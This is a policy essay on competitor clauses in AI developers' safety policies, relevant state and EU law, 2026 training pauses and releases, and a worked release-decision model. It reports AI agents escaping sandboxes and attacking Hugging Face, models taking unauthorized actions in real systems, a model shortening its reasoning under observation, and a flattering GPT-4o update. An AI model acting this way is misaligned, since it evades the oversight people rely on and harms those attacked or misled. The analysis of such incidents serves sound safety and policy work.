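The last row shows how differently OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty. Suppose each company thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival is careless. OpenAI's clause doesn't let it lower its safeguards, because that estimate falls short of rigorous confirmation. Anthropic's appendix doesn't oblige it to wait, because Anthropic doesn't have strong evidence that its rival is careful. Companies are usually uncertain about their rivals, so OpenAI's wording is the stricter of the two here, even though Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety.

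Anthropic has put a procedure where a rule might have been. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and it promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what other companies' models already pose. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, the report must cover four more subjects:

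- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models in use or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and tell the board and the trust afterwards. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

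This procedure is better than the approval rule in OpenAI's clause because it gives a veto to people without a financial interest in the release and makes Anthropic write down the comparison it is relying on. But Anthropic decides whether the procedure applies, so executives who would rather avoid a vote could describe industry-wide risk as moderate, or marginal risk as one consideration among several. The approval is also tied to the periodic report. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't state whether the board and the trust would have to approve that analysis too.

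Outside review is only a partial remedy. Anthropic has to obtain it when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time, so the trust's independence matters more than most of the surrounding wording.

### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic accepts that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

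When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. It had expected that models would cross danger thresholds clearly enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed the quick biological tests, but this did not prove they were dangerous, and stronger models had appeared by the time longer laboratory studies finished. The US government had also become less interested in regulation. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security agencies.

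Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. A company that can't keep a promise will eventually break or reinterpret it, and an honest admission is more useful to the public than either. But this argument supports dropping only the promises that a company can't keep alone, because a company can always decline to release a model, however weak its rivals' safeguards are.

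The claim about safety research is also a weaker reason to release a model than to develop one. A developer that held back a finished model, as Anthropic did with its first Claude, could keep studying it, at least for as long as it could afford to.

Appendix A also sets a higher bar for holding back than the earlier assurance game does. In that game, a developer should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. Appendix A obliges Anthropic to hold back only when it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful. If "strong" means roughly 90%, then between 33% and 90% Anthropic would do better to hold back but wouldn't have promised to. A rival deciding whether to wait would learn little from reading the policy. The high bar makes more sense in a prisoner's dilemma, although a promise made only once would be worth little there anyway.

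Critics have mostly objected to the loss of the old commitment. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, describes an October exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. One of Calvin's complaints, as Mowshowitz lists them, was that version 3 drops the unilateral promise to slow down or stop when the company can't show that the risk is under control. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters on the list better. He defended the new policy as necessary flexibility and described it as one consequence of a strategy that works much better for a company at the frontier.

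Mowshowitz rejects the strategy as well as the policy. He argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if the best practices are still "woefully inadequate", and adds that a company can set an example from second place. The new policy gives his argument some support, because by keeping one list for itself and a more demanding one for the industry, Anthropic concedes that its own plan might not be enough even if carried out perfectly. Mowshowitz doesn't accuse the company of insincerity, and he credits it with real sacrifices for safety.

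The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably didn't all object to the policy for the same reason.

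One reply is that a company doesn't need a binding promise to stop. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. No scenario in the company's appendix obviously required the pause. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. These points count in Anthropic's favour, but they show what its present managers are willing to do, whereas the old commitment was meant to hold even if the managers changed their minds or investors pressured them.

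A second reply is that the old commitment was less firm than its defenders remember. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Versions 2.2 and 3.4 give Anthropic almost the same freedom when it knows a rival is careless, though version 3.4 requires more documentation and, in the hardest cases, agreement from more people. The commitment is mainly weaker when nobody knows how careful the rival is. Under version 2.2, the safeguards stayed in place unless Anthropic had grounds to use the exception, whereas under version 3.4 they are recommendations unless Anthropic has grounds to think its competitors are far behind or demonstrably careful. The critics are right that this is a serious change, but Anthropic could undo it fairly easily by promising to meet its industry-wide recommendations unless it had strong evidence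 that a competitor at its level wasn't meeting them.

The company's board can also change the policy after consulting the trust. It approved dropping the pause commitment this way, and no wording in the policy would have prevented that. A developer that wants rivals to believe its promises would have to make them hard to revoke, for instance by writing them into contracts or making them part of its dealings with regulators.

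### What the law allows

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies choose their own safety standards. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company may therefore loosen its safeguards because of a rival as long as it meets this requirement. It could also include a clause in the framework that allows it to respond to a rival this way, and using the clause would then count as compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

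One detail of the law goes against competitor clauses. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out dangerous information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that underlies chatbots. A developer can therefore argue that information is excluded because it is in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it.

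The duty to explain changes may not apply to the current competitor clauses, because OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document to satisfy the law and kept their older policies as voluntary commitments. If Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its legal framework, the 30-day rule might not apply, although the company's own rules require it to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Calvin complained that Anthropic's legal framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, where the risk of losing control may be highest. Amodei defended that framework, too, as needed for flexibility.

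SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, which includes those used in later fine-tuning, many of the models that matter most in the race fall outside the definition.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments that the governor negotiated. It also requires developers to publish frameworks and give public reasons for material changes, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, under which a court might have had to decide whether a rival's carelessness made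 a risk reasonable.

The European Union comes closest to an absolute limit. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A signatory sets out in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risks from its own model are acceptable. It can use market analysis to estimate those risks, and so may consider rivals' models, but the Code has no exemption for a company whose rivals are less careful.

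A signatory can still revise its framework, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. Since August 2026 the Commission, which the AI Office belongs to, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that lowered a safeguard to just above a careless rival's level could comply fully with its own voluntary policy and still have to convince a European regulator that the remaining risk was acceptable.

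## What developers have done under competitive pressure

Existing laws and policies leave most release decisions to the companies, so their past conduct is some guide to what they will do next. But the public record is short and biased. Companies usually announce when they hold a model back, because restraint looks responsible, but they have reason to keep quiet when they shorten testing. Their stated reasons may also not be their real ones.

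### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare. The programmer Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

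Anthropic apparently thought it was well ahead. AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* says the company estimated that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to match the model's hacking skills. If that was right, a rival was unlikely to release an equivalent during a delay of a few months, and software makers could use the time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* lists Google and Microsoft among the partners, so Anthropic was also giving early access to companies that build competing models.

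Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling. The company had no plans to make this model generally available, but it hoped eventually to let customers use models of the same class safely. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, the public version with safeguards. According to The Next Web, this release briefly made Anthropic the clear leader in publicly available AI.

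This is the best example so far of a developer delaying a release as the theory of option value recommends. Anthropic waited, built filters, and released a safer version while it was still ahead. But this was an easy case, because the company had a long lead by its own estimate, had other models to sell in the meantime, and got good publicity from the news that a model was too dangerous to release. A developer with a rival a few weeks behind would have found the decision much harder.

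### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down after an accident. In July 2026, thousands of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and hundreds of them joined the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down. On 7 August, it concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's Critical level of danger in cybersecurity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some internal work on Astra and delaying the model's wider release.

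OpenAI's own account, published on 18 August, describes two separate pauses in training. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no end date. It continued smaller training runs and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), work on products for customers.

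OpenAI said it paused training because monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the models' abilities. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report in a Chinese business daily, describes suspicions online that the pause was marketing, or that companies would start citing safety to explain away disappointing training runs. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is really for safety. But the stated reason is enough to explain this one, since OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company. Because that danger was obvious, the pause is weak evidence of how OpenAI would weigh a less obvious one against a rival's progress.

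OpenAI released Astra to a small group of vetted organisations on 3 September, 27 days after it first suspected that the model had reached the Critical level. It promised paying customers access within days. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the company's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

The new security measures soon failed. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a service that looks up web addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again until it had closed the gap and tested the repair. This was the first such escape the company had reported since it announced its improvements in August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It was much less serious than the attack in July,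 but it happened inside the kind of environment that OpenAI had just spent weeks securing, so the company had probably resumed training too early. The escape took place in a research system and not in a customer's hands, so it doesn't show that the public release of Astra was a mistake.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic paused some of its own work the same summer, after disclosing in July that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security targets before going back.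 Most of the training had resumed by 1 September.

OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore both holding back part of their training at around the same time. They don't seem to have coordinated this, since each was dealing with its own accidents. Anthropic's pause couldn't have reassured OpenAI while it was happening, because Anthropic announced it only about two weeks after OpenAI had described its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) calls Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. A pause can reassure a rival only once the rival knows about it, so a developer that pauses for its own reasons could also reassure its rivals by announcing the pause on the first day.

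### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which no accident had prompted. The company is postponing pretraining by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic also paused general releases until its misuse filters improved, that some launches had slipped as a result, and that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work.

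Rivals were still advancing, and a day earlier Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and the delay could use up nearly all of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over OpenAI's best public model. But Anthropic had a stronger unreleased model, which it could sell once its filters were ready. The pause in releases will therefore probably cost it sales sooner than the delay in pretraining will.

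The second measure was the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on better models. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so the time lost depends on how much better the new model is.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Progress lost in a 14-day wait | Progress lost in a 60 to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster than with the old model | About 2 days | 10 to 15 days |
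| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 to 45 days |

Critics who call the wait too small are right if each model is only a little better than the last. The wait is meant for periods when research is speeding up sharply, and it has more effect then, but it still delays Anthropic by only a week per model. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

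Other critics suspect Anthropic of serving its own interests. Its shares rose on the news of the delay, which it announced eleven days after they began trading. The timing doesn't settle whether the company was sincere. If it had mainly wanted to impress investors, it would have done better to announce the delay before selling them the shares, but if it had feared that a delay would deter buyers, it had a reason to wait. Anthropic's decision to act without waiting for its rivals is better evidence of sincerity.

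### Releases with less assurance

The clearest cases of rushed releases in 2025 came from three leading developers, which released models without a model card or system card. AI companies usually publish one with each major release to describe the model's abilities, the safety tests and their results.

| Release | The company's explanation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | The release was experimental, and Google had done safety testing | A short model card about three weeks later |
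| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it needed no separate card | Some test results on a public web page in May |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | An outside safety adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous abilities | A model card in August |

Google and OpenAI gave their explanations to the news site TechCrunch, and both explanations had some merit. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, and companies do learn from experimental releases. But the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and calling a release experimental doesn't make it less dangerous. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release of Grok 4 without documentation "reckless". He worked for a competitor,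 but researchers elsewhere made similar complaints.

A company may test a model without publishing the results, so evidence about the testing itself comes mostly from insiders. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its models, when it had once given them months. Some testers had less than a week for the forthcoming o3 model. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could account for much of the time saved, but it helps less with finding dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

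OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April because trials with users had gone well, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The updated model turned out to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and conceded that launching it had been a mistake. The company was reacting to signs that users liked the model, which is a commercial pressure even when no rival is about to launch.

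Astra is the most important example from 2026, though OpenAI took far more precautions with it than developers took with the 2025 releases. Huxiu's *OpenAI正式发布GPT-6 Astra模型，限量开放* (2026) reports that the model can do complex tasks with less written reasoning than its predecessors and shortens that reasoning when it is under observation. That makes it harder for OpenAI to check what the model is doing. OpenAI responded by monitoring Astra's actions and tool use as well as its reasoning, and by limiting high-risk hacking requests in the default version. It charges two and a half times as much for Astra as for Sol, its previous model, so each week of delay was expensive. OpenAI didn't cite competition as a reason for the release date, and the precautions may have been sufficient. But it released Astra, its first Critical model, 16 days after describing many of the new safeguards as still in progress.

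Anthropic's conduct in June drew a different complaint. It filed confidentially to go public on 1 June, published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June, and released Fable 5 on 9 June. A blogger objected in TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* that the company had raised money and filed to go public before warning that AI might be getting too dangerous to build. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* quotes the journalist Tae Kim dismissing the warning as scaremongering.

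The sequence is weak evidence of hypocrisy, though it looks bad. Anthropic had proposed that everyone slow down together, and in a prisoner's dilemma a company would keep releasing its models until it had such a deal, whether or not it sincerely wanted one. The Executive Brief also reports Stanford professor Andrew Hall's suggestion that companies might more easily agree to slow consumer releases than development. Such a deal would protect the public from misuse, but it would do little about accidents like those of July, which happened before release.

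### A withdrawal ordered by the government

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In October, *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the president's June executive order on AI had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

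The episode is not evidence of how Anthropic weighs risk, because the government made the decision. But it shows that a developer that rushes to release ahead of a rival may lose the advantage if the government then withdraws the product. Developers should therefore discount the benefit of an early release by the chance of withdrawal.

### Whether any company has used a competitor clause

No company appears to have announced lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause. The absence is most informative for OpenAI, which promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publicly acknowledge any such adjustment. The release of Astra would have been the obvious occasion for one, but OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for the model and cited those, not a rival's actions, to justify the release.

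According to the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the situation the company rewrote the policy to address "has not yet arisen". Anthropic later announced added safeguards and delayed work, the opposite of what a competitor clause would permit. Google DeepMind's silence is much weaker evidence because its wording didn't require an announcement.

Competition has affected safety standards in less visible ways. A company can release a model without the usual documentation, and without invoking an exception, by calling it experimental or saying it is not a frontier model. It can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, the physicist Max Tegmark objects that AI companies spent years stalling regulation and so created the race that they now say leaves them no choice.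 He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

A company under pressure will tend to avoid a clause that demands evidence and a public admission, because there are easier ways to weaken a safeguard. Monitoring for weaker standards therefore needs to cover how companies classify their models and edit their policies, as well as formal uses of the clause.

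### What restraint has cost

The direct costs are the easiest to measure. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Anthropic's newest filters seem to add only roughly 1%, which suggests that monitoring a model for signs of misalignment takes much more computing power than screening requests for misuse. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million, which is at most about 0.2% of the $6.7 billion that Liu gives as the company's second-quarter revenue. The lost research time must have cost far more. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but published no figure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the pause to affect later releases more than the next one.

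No leading developer appears so far to have lost its market position by holding back a model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for most of the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was still more than $11.5 billion, about 1.7 times that of OpenAI, whose revenue grew by 18%. By the end of July, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

These figures don't show what Anthropic would have earned by releasing the model in April. A fast-growing company can lose a lot of sales and still grow. The growth may also have made the delay easier rather than resulted from it, since a company that is already winning customers can more easily wait.

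The forced withdrawal in June avoids part of this problem because Anthropic didn't choose the timing. It lost its two best models for 19 days, less than a week after its fiercest critics had accused it of exaggerating the danger. Its revenue was still growing strongly a month later, which is some evidence that customers don't leave permanently over an absence of a few weeks. But customers could still use Anthropic's older models, and they knew that the government, not the company, had taken the best ones away.

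Restraint can attract customers. Atlas Daily reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused the Pentagon's demands over the use of its models. But that dispute was about military use and surveillance, and people who admire a company for defying the government may be less pleased when it delays a product they want.

All this evidence concerns delays of weeks or a few months by companies at or near the front. Nobody has seen what happens when a leading developer delays for a year, or when one that is already behind pauses. The November delays will be a better test than anything so far, because Anthropic has a close rival, delayed voluntarily, and now has public shareholders who can object.

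## One release decision worked through with numbers

Suppose the developer in the invented example has a third choice besides releasing its system to everyone now or holding it back for further safety work. It can release the system only to vetted users, with the riskiest abilities blocked. This restricted release carries a 0.8% chance of catastrophe and brings 6 of the 10 units of benefit. The other figures stay the same. Releasing to everyone carries a 2% risk now and 0.5% after further work, the rival has an 80% chance of releasing a system with a 4% risk, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 units.

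Each option gets a score:

score = benefit − 1,000 × (total risk with this option − total risk if the developer holds back)

Holding back always scores 0, because the formula compares the other options with it. An option with a negative score is worse than waiting.

### Four sets of assumptions

The developer doesn't know how the dangers of the two systems combine or how its choice will affect the rival, so it calculates the scores under four assumptions. The dangers may be independent, or they may be fully substitutable, which means wrongdoers use the riskiest system they can get.

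The last two assumptions keep the dangers independent but let the developer's choice affect the rival. In the first, the rival releases with a probability of 0.8 after a full release, 0.65 after a restricted one and 0.5 if the developer holds back. In the second, a developer that holds back loses its influence over the industry, and the rival's risk rises from 4% to 6%. The rival's probability of releasing stays at 0.8.

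The first table gives the total chance of catastrophe. Where the dangers are independent, each calculation multiplies the chance that the developer's system causes no catastrophe by the chance that the rival's system causes none. In the first row, the chance for the rival's system is 1 − 0.8 × 4%, or 0.968.

| Assumption | Full release | Restricted release | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dangers | 1 − 0.98 × 0.968 = 5.136% | 1 − 0.992 × 0.968 = 3.974% | 1 − 0.995 × 0.968 = 3.684% |
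| Substitutable dangers | 3.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 3.6% | 3.2% + 0.2 × 0.8% = 3.36% | 3.2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 3.3% |
| Rival responds | 1 − 0.98 × 0.968 = 5.136% | 1 − 0.992 × 0.974 = 3.379% | 1 − 0.995 × 0.98 = 2.49% |
| Holding back loses influence | 1 − 0.98 × 0.968 = 5.136% | 1 − 0.992 × 0.968 = 3.974% | 1 − 0.995 × 0.952 = 5.276% |

The second table turns these totals into scores.

| Assumption | Full release | Restricted release | Holding back | Best choice |
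|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dangers | 10 − 14.5 = −4.5 | 6 − 2.9 = 3.1 | 0 | Restrict |
| Substitutable dangers | 10 − 3 = 7.0 | 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 | 0 | Release |
| Rival responds | 10 − 26.5 = −16.5 | 6 − 8.9 = −2.9 | 0 | Hold back |
| Holding back loses influence | 10 + 1.4 = 11.4 | 6 + 13.0 = 19.0 | 0 | Restrict |

If the dangers are independent, restricting the release gives up 4 units of benefit and avoids 11.6 units of expected loss. If the dangers are substitutable, restricting it avoids only 2.4 units of expected loss, because wrongdoers can probably use the rival's system anyway. Full release is then the best choice, unless the developer caps absolute risk below 2%.

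That result also depends on the rival being likely to release. With substitutable dangers, full release beats restricted release only if the rival's chance of releasing is above two-thirds. The rival has only a 31% chance of releasing during the three months of further safety work. If most of the extra danger falls in that period, full release scores −0.35 and restricted release scores 3.93, so the developer should restrict the release.

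Substitution is sometimes obvious, though rarely in claims about weapons or hacking. For example, the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) exempts a model from its security requirements if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

A developer that can't tell whether the dangers are independent or substitutable can use minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice. That shortfall is 7.6 units for full release, 1.6 for restricted release and 7.0 for holding back, so the developer should choose restricted release. Maximizing expected value leads to the same choice unless the developer is more than about 83% sure that the dangers are substitutable.

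If the rival responds, the developer should hold back, and the response doesn't have to be as strong as in the table. With independent dangers, holding back beats restricted release if a restricted release raises the rival's chance of releasing by more than about 8 percentage points. With substitutable dangers, holding back is still best if the rival responds as strongly as in the table, since full release then scores −3.5 and restricted release −0.3.

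The table assumes that a restricted release preserves all of the developer's influence. If it preserved only half, so that the rival's risk rose to 5%, restricted release would score 11.1, slightly less than full release. Full release would be as good as holding back if waiting raised the rival's risk from 4% to just 4.6%. A developer would struggle to measure such a small increase, which makes it easy to claim without evidence.

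Across all four assumptions, restricted release is never more than 2.9 units worse than the best choice, while full release can be 16.5 units worse and holding back can be 19 units worse. Restricted release does well partly because of the figures chosen for it. If the dangers are independent and the rival doesn't respond, restricted release has to bring at least 2.9 units of benefit to beat holding back.

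### A model of giving defenders early access

A more detailed calculation also favours restricted release for models that are good at hacking. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares releasing a model to everyone at once, giving it to defenders first, and withholding it from everyone for 48 weeks. In the paper's model, defenders have to find a software flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and build a working attack.

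Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, so giving both sides a better model doesn't help defenders much. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per week. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early brought the rate back to 0.27. Anthropic actually gave defenders a nine-week head start, although the public version that followed had filters against hacking.

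Landolt and colleagues redrew their uncertain inputs 150 times for each of four pairs of successive models, and releasing to defenders first was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. The weakest inputs are the weekly success rates, which five AI "experts", all running on GPT-5.1, estimated after reading benchmark results. There was no public data on the cost of delay, so the researchers tried a range of values.

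Their model also has only one developer, but the rival here has an estimated 59% chance of releasing within six months, as calculated earlier. If its system were equally good at hacking and open to everyone, a 24-week head start would probably end early.

Early access for defenders could still improve restricted release in the invented example, because their patches would also protect people from the rival's system. If the patches cut the rival's risk from 4% to 3.5%, the score for restricted release with independent dangers would rise from 3.1 to 7.1.

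### What changes the answer

How dangerous a rival is hardly matters to the release decision if the dangers are independent and the rival doesn't respond, though a developer arguing for release will probably talk about it. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Full release | Restricted release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.5 | 3.1 | Restrict |
| Rival's risk doubles to 8% | −4.0 | 3.2 | Restrict |
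| Rival's chance of releasing halves to 40% | −4.8 | 3.0 | Restrict |
| All three of the developer's own risks double | −19.0 | 0.2 | Restrict, barely |
| Only the restricted release's risk doubles, to 1.6% | −4.5 | −4.6 | Hold back |

Doubling the rival's risk changes the scores by half a unit or less. The rival's system adds its danger whichever option the developer chooses, so most of that danger cancels out when the options are compared. With substitutable dangers, the doubling has no effect, because wrongdoers already preferred the rival's system. By contrast, switching from independent to substitutable dangers changes the best choice from restricting to releasing, and letting the rival respond changes it to holding back.

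The decision also depends on the developer's own restrictions. If the dangers are independent and the rival doesn't respond, restricted release is better than holding back only while its risk stays below about 1.1%. An estimate of 0.8% is only slightly below that threshold, and estimates of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### The measurements worth paying for

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures the value of a piece of information by how much it would reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. Information that couldn't change the decision has no value by this measure.

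Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the rival won't respond and that it will respond as in the earlier table. Without more information, restricting is worth 3.1 units half the time and −2.9 the other half, or 0.1 on average. If the developer knew which would happen, it would restrict in the first case and hold back in the second, for an average of 1.5. Knowing the rival's response is therefore worth about 1.4 units. The table applies the same method to three other questions, assuming the dangers are independent unless the question is about them.

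| Question | Possible answers | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the rival's system? | 4% or 8%, equally likely | 0 |
| How do the dangers combine? | Independent or substitutable, equally likely | 0.8 units |
| Will the rival respond? | Not at all or as in the earlier table, equally likely | 1.4 units |
| How well do the restrictions work? | The risk is 0.5% (75% likely) or 1.7% (25% likely) | 1.4 units |

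These are upper limits because real tests are imperfect. Different weights would also change the ranking. But 1.4 units is 14% of the total benefit of full release, enough to justify a lot of testing.

The developer can learn how the rival is likely to respond by checking whether its own past releases moved rivals' launch dates, or by asking the rival and having outside evaluators check the answer. It can test the restrictions by paying people to attack the filters and by auditing who actually has access. The audit matters because filters can fail simply because traffic is mislabelled, as happened when Anthropic mistook a contractor's traffic for internal use.

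Finding out how the dangers combine requires running the same dangerous tasks on the developer's system, the rival's system and both together. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

Testing cannot make the inputs exact. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) bases its argument on a simple model of how much AI helps wrongdoers, and describes the model's parameters as highly uncertain. It argues that such a model is generally better than none, but calls for caution when the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details. Writing down which errors would change the decision is more useful than making every estimate pessimistic, because overly conservative tests can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

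### The decision record

The record below assumes that a release of either kind raises the rival's chance of releasing from 75% to 80% on average.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restricted release now, with full release held back until further safety work is done |
| Benefit | Full release 10 units; restricted release 4–8, average 6; based on sales forecasts and estimated benefits to users |
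| Risk of full release now | 0.5–6%, average 2%; based on capability and safeguard tests |
| Risk after further work | 0.25–1%, average 0.5%; based on the faults that the work should fix |
| Risk of restricted release | 0.5–1.7%, average 0.8%; based on attacks on the filters and an access audit |
| Rival's risk | 2–8%, average 4%; based on outside tests of its public models |
| Rival's chance of releasing within a year | 45–95%, average 80%; based on test scores and past launches |
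| Effect of a release on that chance | 0–15 points, average 5; mostly judgement |
| Baseline | Systems that rivals have released or will release within a year; the risk team chose it before the final safety tests |
| Scores with independent dangers | Full release −6.5, restricted release 1.1, holding back 0 |
| Scores with substitutable dangers | Full release 5.3, restricted release 3.7, holding back 0 |
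| Approvers | The chief executive, the head of safety and the board, with an outside reviewer's opinion and any dissent attached |
| Hold back instead if | The restricted release's risk is above 0.9%, its benefit is below 4.9 units, or a release raises the rival's chance of releasing by more than 8 points |
| Release fully instead if | The developer becomes more than 83% sure that the dangers are substitutable, and the risk is below its ceiling |
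| Review | In three months, or at once if the rival releases, the filters fail or a serious incident occurs |

The three limits for holding back assume that the dangers are independent and that only one input changes at a time. They lie inside the recorded ranges, so the decision is close. That favours an early review and hosting the system on the developer's own computers, where the developer can withdraw access if the estimates get worse.

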